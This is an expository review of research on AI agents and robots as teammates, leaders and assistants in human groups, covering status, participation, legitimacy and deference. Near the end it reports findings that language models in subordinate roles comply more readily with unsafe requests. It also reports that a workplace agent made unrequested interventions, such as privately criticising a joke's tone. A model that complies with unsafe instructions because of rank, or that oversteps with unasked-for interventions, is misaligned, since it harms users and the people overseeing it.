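Results from the same laboratory a year earlier are another reason for caution. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studied 179 students in 37 all-human teams of three and 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items for surviving on the Moon or in the cold. Students with and without an AI teammate did not differ significantly in responsiveness (0.092 against 0.080, p = 0.19) or social impact. This may be because everyone had to keep naming the same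 15 items. The averages may also include students' exchanges with the AI, as in Mia's case.

The AI in that study dominated the discussion because its messages were longer. It sent about 40% of the messages but wrote roughly 70% of the words, averaging 31 words per message while its teammates averaged 8. (The paper's table appears to swap the two averages, but according to its text the AI's messages were longer.) Once students recognised the AI, they treated it as a "secretary" and asked it to repeat or reorder the list, but they also deferred to it on the decision itself by asking it to confirm their judgements.

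People may also turn to an AI because it feels safer. Participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a study of ethics discussions between several people and several AI agents, often directed questions and criticism to the agents because they worried that questioning another person might seem confrontational and harm their relationship. This could be a relief for a junior member, but someone whom nobody questions has fewer chances to show what they know.

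Other studies have found similar changes in teams' conversations. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI talked less than all-human teams, and the AI talked more than its human teammates. As the task became harder, all-human teams talked slightly more and teams with an AI talked less. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial presented in April 2026, students in human-only teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than students who worked with an AI.

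### A lower rank for everyone or a flatter ranking

The students' lower status could mean two different things. Suppose that, without an AI, two students would rate their own standing at 6 and 4 out of 7. If the AI lowers both ratings by a point, to 5 and 3, the first student still ranks well above the second. If the AI displaces only the leading student, both rate their standing at 4 and neither ranks above the other. The average falls from 5 to 4 in both cases, so it can't show which happened.

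Expectation states theory suggests that both would fall, since adding a third member needn't change the gap between what the group expects of each. Evidence on talk is consistent with this. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) scored how equally learners took part, with 1 meaning perfect equality. The median was 0.87 in all-human groups, 0.89 with a supportive AI and 0.88 with a contrarian one (p = 0.68). Learners also sent about the same number of messages in each condition. But participation was already nearly equal in the all-human groups, so an AI had little inequality to remove.

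In a real team, losing speaking time could widen the status gap between senior members and newcomers. Senior members already have a title and a track record, but newcomers have to build a reputation by contributing. If an AI takes a third of everyone's speaking time, newcomers probably lose more. Nixon's teams couldn't show this because they were newly formed and had no leader.

They also had only 18 minutes to get used to the AI. A follow-up, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), tracked 48 students in 17 teams through five weekly chats of about ten minutes. The platform limited the AI to about 30% of turns, slightly more than an equal share in a team of three students and an AI. The AI questioned quick agreement in nine teams, and in the other eight it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out contributions that others had overlooked.

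Teams with the inclusive AI rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the last session (p = 0.015). On this measure, a study of the first session alone would have favoured the AI that did worse in the end. Students rated the inclusive AI less helpful throughout, and one description of it was "annoying cheerleader". Teams that found their AI less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64), so students may have bonded over a shared irritation.

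Every team had an AI, so the follow-up can't show whether the negative social effect fades with time. The survey also covered how unequal the conversation seemed, which is more closely related to rank than collaboration is, but Nixon and colleagues report no result for it.

### Teammates who agree and teammates who object

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) separated an AI's manner from how much it talks. They recruited 905 people online for ten-minute text chats in groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members. A supportive AI encouraged people and looked for agreement, while a contrarian one questioned assumptions and argued back. The groups ranked survival items, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or invented a film plot.

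Yan and colleagues limited how often the AI could post. It checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, or about 12 messages in ten minutes. It could not send more than three in a row.

Nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI, and all team members went by Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Afterwards, participants labelled 30.8% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates as AI, so they could hardly tell the difference. Likewise, the 786 people in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did no better than chance at telling AI from humans.

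People in groups with one contrarian AI reported less psychological safety than people in all-human groups, by 0.67 standard deviations. Coders who didn't know which groups had an AI also rated their discussions worse, by 0.86. With one supportive AI, discussions were rated better by 0.59, and psychological safety didn't change significantly. The results held after Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well people detected the AI. However, their statistical model let the effects differ by task, and in the usual version of such a model these figures apply to only one of the three tasks, so they may not be typical of all three.

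The one clear benefit of the contrarian AI was that people who had worked with it improved 0.88 standard deviations more on the survival ranking than people in all-human groups. So a team can feel less safe and still reason better, at least when the problem has a right answer.

An AI that people can't identify as one has an advantage over a labelled AI, such as the one that some seniors ignored in Lee's experiment. Yan's participants had no label to justify ignoring Kevin, so they treated his objections as a colleague's. They also mistook human teammates for AI in more than a quarter of their judgements about them, and a person mistaken for a chatbot may find it harder to persuade colleagues.

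### Whose wording the group adopts

People treat wording differently when they think it came from an AI. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how a group of 24 comes to describe something in the same way. In each of 40 rounds, members paired with a random partner. Both saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces and wrote one sentence describing it. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score that determined their pay. People knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

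The researchers changed the number of agents and measured how similar everyone's descriptions were in the last round:

| AI share of the group | People and agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | Agents (not significant) |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | People |
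| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.73 | People |

When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and slightly increased agreement. When agents made up a third or half of the group, its members agreed less, because neither side fully adopted the other's language. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the group largely used the agents' language. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

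When agents made up a third of the group in Chen and colleagues' study, each agent used the words that lasted about 1.5 times as often as each person did while those words were first spreading. Agents therefore accounted for roughly 44% of these early uses. The paper reports that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, but that figure is adjusted for group size. The formula divides each side's early uses of a word by that side's share of the group, so a score of 50% means that people and agents contributed equally per head. On a similar score for the underlying ideas, people still led when agents were a third of the group, and agents took the lead when they made up half.

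The agents were copies of one model, so they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. A person who met several agents in a row saw much the same description each time and was rewarded for matching it. The designers could also adjust the agents' influence. When Chen and colleagues instructed the agents to stick to their own wording, the agents shaped the group's ideas more and the group agreed less. When instructed to copy their partners, the agents influenced ideas less, and agreement didn't change significantly.

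After the game, people rated how willing they would be to adopt sentences from their partners. On a five-point scale, they were about half a point less willing when they believed the partner was an AI, and more willing when the sentence was close to what the rest of the group was writing. Compared with people in the group with three agents, the six people in the group with 18 agents were more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took for AI, but agreed less with the final description. They seem to have gone along with wording they didn't much like because it had become the norm.

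The numbers of participants imply that Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each AI share, which is a serious weakness. All the groups also described the same figure. Members of a group influence each other for 40 rounds, so they aren't independent observations, and the small p-values don't show how much two groups with the same mix would differ. The drop at a third could be partly due to chance in one group. The participants were also recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, so they may have been more willing to copy a fluent partner than native speakers would be.

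The game had no ranks, but it suggests how an AI could favour some people over others. Someone who already writes like the model would start close to the group's eventual wording, and colleagues would adopt that person's sentences more easily. In a workplace, this might help people who are comfortable with formal, abstract English and hurt those who explain things through examples from their own work, though nobody has tested this.

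### People on one side and AI on the other

An AI teammate that people can recognise as AI may also divide a team. In the University of Arizona's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Team?*, researcher Agrim Sachdeva describes a study in which teams created a retail advertisement from text, an image and a slide design. The teams ranged from all human to one person with three AI agents. When people and agents were equal in number, people were more likely to see a faultline between themselves and the agents. When agents outnumbered people, people identified less with the team and were less satisfied, although the advertisements were about as good. One visible agent in a mostly human team didn't cause the same problem.

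Sachdeva gives no sample size or effect sizes in the interview, so the strength of these results is hard to judge. The results are consistent with the robot liaison experiment, in which a role that set one person apart seemed to matter most when it matched an existing split. Equal numbers may make a split easier to see because each side is large enough to look like a group. A lone person among three agents can't form a human side, and so loses the feeling of having a team.

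Treating a chatbot as an outsider can also bring the people on a team closer together. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used people's pronouns to study whom they counted as part of their group. People found it easier to treat an unhelpful AI as an outsider when it sounded robotic, and their own cohesion grew. When it sounded human, they couldn't easily exclude it and cohesion was low. If the same happened in a team with ranks, a junior and a senior member might become closer by complaining about the same chatbot, though this wouldn't necessarily give the junior member more say.

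### How the three mechanisms differ

An AI leaves people less room to speak whether or not they recognise it as an AI, and one talkative AI is enough to do this. Limiting its turns is the obvious remedy, but that doesn't necessarily make it harmless. Yan's contrarian AI kept to a limit and still made people feel less safe.

An AI's influence on a team's shared wording seems to depend more on how many of the members are AIs. One AI in a team of three is a third of the members, the share at which people in Chen's game began to move towards the agents. A single AI may have less influence because it has no copies to repeat its phrases. It probably still has some, since the *Cognitive Spillover* experiments found that team members picked up an AI's particular terms.

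A split between people and AI, by contrast, requires people to know which members are machines. Sachdeva recommends keeping visible agents in the minority, never leaving one person alone with one agent, and having a single visible AI that coordinates any others behind the scenes. These steps would probably make a team feel less divided. But having a single visible AI would also hide how much of the team's work and wording comes from machines, and people in Chen's game resisted the agents' wording mainly when they thought they were dealing with an AI. A team could feel less divided and still know what the machines contributed if its visible AI reported which suggestions came from other agents and how many agents had contributed.

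## Machines that give orders and machines that take them

The chatbots in those teams had no formal rank, but organisations also place machines in the chain of command, above people as supervisors or below them as assistants that a whole team can instruct. A machine's position affects how readily people follow it and can change how they regard the humans who work above, below or alongside it.

### A robot in charge

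In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested whether people follow a robot's suggestions more readily when it is in charge. Thirty-two people did hard memory and attention tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot. For half of them, chosen at random, Pepper acted as the experimenter and invited them into a room with no other person in it. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. In both versions, participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and could then change their answer.

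The robot Pepper had more influence as a helper than as a leader. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women. When Pepper was in charge, it was about 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men. The four groups averaged only eight people each, so the difference between men and women is very uncertain.

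In the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Pepper controlled money both as a helper and as the experimenter. It offered rewards for correct answers on the first run through the tasks and penalties for wrong ones on the second. In French and Raven's terms, the two roles had the same reward and coercive power but differed in legitimate power. The more senior role seems to have made Pepper less persuasive. Pepper was also more persuasive with rewards than with penalties, but the rewards always came first, so participants may have relied on it less as they got used to the tasks.

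Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants didn't see the robot as a legitimate authority, found its behaviour domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Another possible explanation is that a human experimenter introduced the helper, implicitly vouching for it, but nobody vouched for the robot in charge. Saunderson, who watched through a camera, told Popular Science that most people who met the robot alone were visibly uncomfortable at first.

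*Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* (Hou, Lee and Jung, 2023) found that robots in power can influence decisions more than humans do. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment. Each participant worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced the participant significantly more.

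These results conflict less than they seem to, because Saunderson and Nejat compared one robot in two roles, while Hou, Lee and Jung compared a robot with a human. A robot could lose influence by becoming the boss and still have more than a human colleague with no authority. If such a colleague had been 25% persuasive in the Pepper experiment, the robot in charge, at roughly 35%, would have been more persuasive. However, the experiments do disagree about whether authority increases or reduces a robot's influence.

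Other studies also give mixed results on whether people obey robots. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes an experiment in which people kept renaming files when a small robot insisted, though many argued with it and all knew they could leave. Sembroski and colleagues (2017) found that people usually followed a human's instructions over a robot's. They followed the robot when they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority, according to the 2024 review by Hou and colleagues. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports Polish research, published in 2025, in which people obeyed a robot supervisor less than a human one and worked less efficiently under it.

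### Why people accept some machine bosses

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, argue that the missing factor is legitimacy. They ran three preregistered experiments with 431 participants in total. Participants worked online with a virtual partner, using a sliding scale to make allocation decisions under uncertainty. Whoever led controlled the final decision and the bonus.

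The first two experiments varied whether a robot or a human had this power and whether the appointment seemed justified. Some participants got a reason to see the appointment as legitimate, others got a reason to see it as illegitimate, and the rest got no explanation. The reasons concerned how competent the leader was and how fairly it had been appointed. Participants complied more with a robot when its power seemed legitimate than when it did not.

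In the third experiment, Cao and colleagues looked at what people assume by themselves in a more realistic collaboration. Participants saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human leader and complied with it less. The difference in legitimacy accounted for the difference in compliance. Researchers call this mediation, and they test it by splitting an effect in two:

total effect = a × b + c′

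Here a is how much the robot lowers perceived legitimacy, b is how much compliance rises with each extra point of legitimacy, and c′ is the robot's remaining effect on compliance. Suppose people rate a robot leader one point less legitimate than a human one, and each point of legitimacy goes with a shift of 5 units towards the leader's answer. People then move 5 units less for the robot through the legitimacy path. If they move 6 units less in total for a robot than for a human, legitimacy accounts for five sixths of the gap.

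A mediation analysis can't establish the causal order on its own, because people may rate a leader as more legitimate after complying with it. The first two experiments make this explanation less likely, because compliance changed when they varied the reasons for accepting the robot.

The findings come from a simulated collaboration on a website, and each participant dealt with one leader. A robot that leads several people at once may gain or lose legitimacy as they watch one another obey it. Cao and colleagues describe their justifications as relatively weak, which may be why some attitudes changed less than behaviour did. Their account fits Pepper, which gave participants no reason why it should be in charge. But they didn't rerun the earlier experiments, so their explanation of the older conflict is plausible but not demonstrated.

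Legitimacy makes people more likely to follow a machine's orders, whether or not the orders are right. In the tower experiment, the cover story that the software had been trained on hundreds of teams gave people a reason to accept an arbitrary split of the blocks. An employer could similarly give workers a reason to accept a machine manager's arbitrary decisions by convincing them that it is competent.

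People also apply their beliefs about gender to machine managers. Cui and Yasseri (2026) had teams of three solve a puzzle, after which an AI or human manager gave one member a small bonus. Participants who were denied the bonus reacted more negatively when the manager was an AI presented as female, although the decision was the same. Giving a machine manager a female name or voice may therefore provoke some of the resistance that women managers face.

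### The standing of people under an algorithm

Having a machine as a boss can lower people's standing even when they accept it in that role. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (2024), by Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies of management by software. People believed that having an algorithm as a manager, rather than a human, lowers a worker's status in the eyes of others. They also expected to feel worse about remote jobs with an algorithmic manager, and the expected loss of status helped explain this.

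Two further studies traced the belief to people taking an algorithmic manager as a sign that a job's tasks were simple, whether they were judging themselves or someone else. For the last study, Jago and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to build a working manager that gave instructions, feedback and money, and people still inferred lower status.

Under expectation states theory, this inference would change the ranking within a team only if it applied to some members and not others. If software manages everyone, the whole team may lose respect among outsiders while its internal order stays the same. If software manages the warehouse staff and a person manages the planners they work with, the planners gain an advantage unrelated to how well either group does its job. Companies may well automate the management of simple jobs first. The inference would then often be correct, which would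 make it harder to overcome for someone who does complex work under a software manager.

The studies measured beliefs and forecasts, so they don't show whether colleagues actually interrupt these workers more or take their advice less. The association may also weaken as software directs more skilled work. In the Darden School of Business' *Robots at the Helm*, Raveendhran recommends speeding up this change by stressing that AI tools also serve people in highly complex jobs.

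Later research has looked more at motivation and pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes earlier findings as contradictory. In some studies, AI management reduced motivation because people thought AI could not evaluate them fairly or respectfully. In others, it raised productivity, particularly among workers who expected a human manager to be biased against them.

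This creates an awkward choice for people who already have low status. A woman in a male-dominated team might get a fairer assessment from software but lose her colleagues' respect for having a software manager. Lower pay could reduce their respect further, because expectation states theory holds that people infer competence partly from rewards. None of these studies measured that combination.

Working above or alongside a machine may raise a person's status. *Unexpected Consequences of Cobotic Service Teams* (2025) proposes that customers see a service worker as more powerful, and so comply more, when the worker's partner is a robot rather than a person. When the robot leads the team, customers feel less comfortable and see the leader as having less legitimate authority, according to the Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters*. Customers' reactions may differ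 from those of colleagues, who can see what the robot contributes.

### An intern with nine bosses

Most companies that introduce AI agents don't give them authority over staff. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied Team Agent, an AI agent that more than 20 teams at their own company used over five months. It had its own account and could read a team's chats, documents and bug reports. It summarised discussions, scheduled meetings and filed bugs, sometimes unprompted. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, 8 of whom had used it for a month or less.

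Any member of a team could instruct the agent, and nobody had settled whose instructions came first. One participant compared it to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". An administrator in each team chose which shared files the agent could read by default and could limit whom it messaged privately. This gave administrators, senior or not, some power over their colleagues. One participant complained that nobody on the team had agreed to private messages, although the system was supposed to require consent.

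In the UK pharmacies, pharmacists and technicians helped to set the dispensing robot's queue, and the assistants' work came last. If a team sets no rule for how its agent should handle conflicting instructions, the order depends on who asks most often or how the language model happens to rank their requests.

Participants called the agent a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" or a new hire. Qadri and colleagues interpret these labels as demotion, a way of saying that people have power over the agent and not the reverse. Some teams also managed the agent like a junior employee. One gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another participant said the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." A third pointed out that junior employees start with easy tasks and get more freedom when they do them well, while the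 agent had gone straight to difficult tasks and done mediocre work.

The comparison with an intern fails when the agent needs help. One participant said that people take time to explain things to a junior colleague but ask what value an agent brings when it needs the same help. Calling the agent an intern may also hide harm to human juniors. A manager in the study wanted to keep some responsibilities for people so that they could improve and advance in their careers. Although the interviews didn't test this, newcomers may lose a way to advance if the agent takes over the easy tasks through which they earn trust, much as trainee surgeons lost practice to the robot.

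### When workers accept a nudge

The agent could also tell people what to do. Some participants disliked this on principle, and one said that people don't want to be "babysat". But several welcomed particular interventions, and the difference seems to depend largely on the subject:

| What the agent did | How a participant described it |
|---|---|
| Suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting | Appreciated it |
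| Asked two people dominating a 1,500-person channel to use a side thread | Said it "acted very nicely" |
| Privately told someone that their work had drifted from the team's plan | Viewed it favourably |
| Offered mediation during a lively debate | Found it unnecessary |
| Privately criticised the tone of a sarcastic joke | "Freaked" out |

Participants tended to accept nudges about the work or the flow of conversation, which they could check against a plan or a busy channel. They objected more when the agent judged a person's manner or mistook a healthy argument for a conflict. One said that this kind of feedback "is a manager thing". In one exception, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking, and it privately asked the lead to give such feedback offline in future. The lead was impressed enough to share the message with the group.

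A manager also said it would be good if the agent pointed out a manager's bad behaviour in a team chat when no one else was willing to. The nurses who imagined a robotic crash cart wanted much the same thing. Here the person with authority welcomed the idea, but he was describing a hypothetical situation, and the surgeon who dismissed his staff's warnings might also have endorsed it in an interview.

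How the agent was introduced also mattered. People whose teams had chosen to experiment with it forgave its early mistakes, while a participant who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" resented its interventions. This fits what Cao and colleagues found about fair procedures, but the evidence is weaker because people who came to dislike the agent may remember its introduction less favorably.

The agent also affected how visible people were to their colleagues. One participant had posted a design document that got lost in a chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a design document, the agent retrieved that one, and the lead and others approved it. But another participant said that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and didn't reply. Newcomers would probably suffer most, because they ask for more help and know fewer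 people to ask privately.

Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, into private chats without the agent. A team that does this often may end up with a more exclusive inner circle. Qadri and colleagues studied one agent at one company and didn't measure whether anyone's influence changed. The interviewers had no part in designing the agent, but its developers co-wrote the paper.

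### Relying on an agent and deferring to it

People may follow an agent's suggestions without question even if they call it an intern. In *From Passive Tools to Autonomous Teammates* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues report a field experiment on software development that covered 160 team-weeks. They varied how much autonomy the agents had and analysed logs of how people worked with them. More autonomy gave the agents expert power, which improved team performance. It also raised the agents' social status, which lowered performance because people complied blindly and engaged less with the work.

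Expert power and status are easy to confuse because both involve apparent competence. An agent has expert power when a team needs its code, and status when the team assumes the code is good without checking it. For example, a developer who relies on an agent to write a difficult function and then tests it gives the agent a lot of expert power but little unearned respect.

The two effects partly cancel out, which Wang and colleagues call masking. Suppose greater autonomy raises a team's performance score by 8 points through expert power and lowers it by 3 through blind compliance. A manager who looked only at the net gain of 5 would see no reason for concern, although the team could get closer to 8 by checking the agent's work. Wang and colleagues recommend a workflow in which people are responsible for final approval.

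The strength of the evidence in Wang and colleagues' short paper is unclear, because 160 team-weeks could mean 40 teams for four weeks or 10 teams for sixteen. Ten teams would be much weaker evidence about teams in general. The paper's statistical model accounts for repeated observations, but that can't make up for a small number of teams.

Blind compliance also affects people's standing with one another. If developers approve an agent's work without checking it, the colleague who would have found the errors has fewer chances to show skill, and whoever instructs the agent gains influence over the result. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues studied the agent's rank, not how developers ranked one another.

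An experiment by Chung and Yang, summarised in Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026), examined the leader's perspective. A human leader directed one human and two AI agents in a block-moving task. Some agents had high ability and high integrity, some had low ability, and some had low integrity.

Leaders generally preferred the human subordinate, and their trust in that person stayed stable. Their trust in the agents fell significantly when the agents had low ability or integrity, and it fell more for low integrity. Leaders gave people a baseline of trust because people can adapt, but they judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. Working beside an unreliable agent may therefore make a human subordinate look better even if that person's work hasn't changed.

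However, the experiment varied the agents' traits, so trust in the humans may have stayed stable partly because their behaviour did. A leader might lose faith just as quickly in a person who acted without integrity. The preference could also fade in workplaces where agents do a larger share of the skilled work than they did in the experiment. A human subordinate whom the leader values mainly for adaptability has a less secure position if the agents become adaptable too.

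### Language models that respond to rank

An agent that takes instructions from a whole team may also respond differently to a director than to a trainee. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave language models high-status or low-status roles, such as school principal and teacher or judge and lawyer, and had them talk over several turns. The researchers measured how closely the models matched each other's language, which pronouns they used, how often they persuaded each other and whether they complied with unsafe requests.

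The models generally yielded more to higher-ranked speakers, as people tend to, although the effects varied. "When we tell a chatbot it's the boss, it starts talking like a boss," Vijjini said in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*. A model in a subordinate role may also be more willing to follow unsafe instructions, so rank matters for safety as well as fairness.

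Barkett's thesis gives a clearer idea of what sets off this deference. Between two copies of one model, the labels made the senior copy more stubborn and the junior copy more deferential by similar amounts. The effect was less even when Barkett paired a newer model with an older one. These are the percentages of trials in which each moved its rating towards its partner's:

| Labels | Newer model | Older model |
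|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Newer model senior | 37% | 78% |
| Older model senior | 77% | 74% |

When the newer model was labelled senior, it moved towards its partner's answer half as often as with equal labels, while the older model deferred exactly as much as before. An agent that a company describes as the senior expert may therefore become less willing to revise an answer when a colleague disagrees.

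The wording of the label also mattered. In a pilot version, Barkett gave the models only credentials and descriptions of their expertise, and the gap was 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The gap reached 35 points when the instructions named a leader and stated whose judgement took precedence. The models seem to have relied more on an explicit rule about whom to believe than on descriptions of expertise.

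Barkett concludes from the high deference in most of the mixed pairs that differences in ability outweigh rank. But a model could count as deferring only if its partner's first rating differed from its own. Two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do, so the copies would have fewer chances to defer. The newer model also moved towards the older one in 76% of trials with equal labels, which is odd if it recognised that its own judgement was better.

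No people took part in these tests, so they don't directly show that an agent would strengthen the ranking in a human team. For that to happen, the agent would have to respond to members' ranks, and the members would have to go along with it. An agent might give the director's comments more space in a summary, do the director's tasks first or drop a trainee's objection once the director had rejected it. Given the blind compliance that Wang and colleagues describe, the team would probably often accept the result. But agents don't always take account of rank. Team Agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, as though the executive were an ordinary engineer.

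A direct test of whether an AI agent changes people's relative influence could use pairs of strangers who believe they are equals and share one agent. Researchers would secretly tell the agent that one of them, chosen at random, is the senior. Each person would have reasons to prefer a different but equally good option, and the pair would have to choose one. If the agent had no effect, pairs would choose the senior's option half the time. About 85 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%.

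The researchers could then remove the agent and have each pair do the pattern-judging task from expectation states research. If the hidden senior kept their own answer more often than the partner did, the agent would have created a ranking that lasted after it was gone. Another version could show the titles to the people as well, which is closer to an ordinary workplace. The researchers would need to compare these pairs with pairs whose agent can't see the titles, because people would defer to the senior even if the agent did nothing to favor them.
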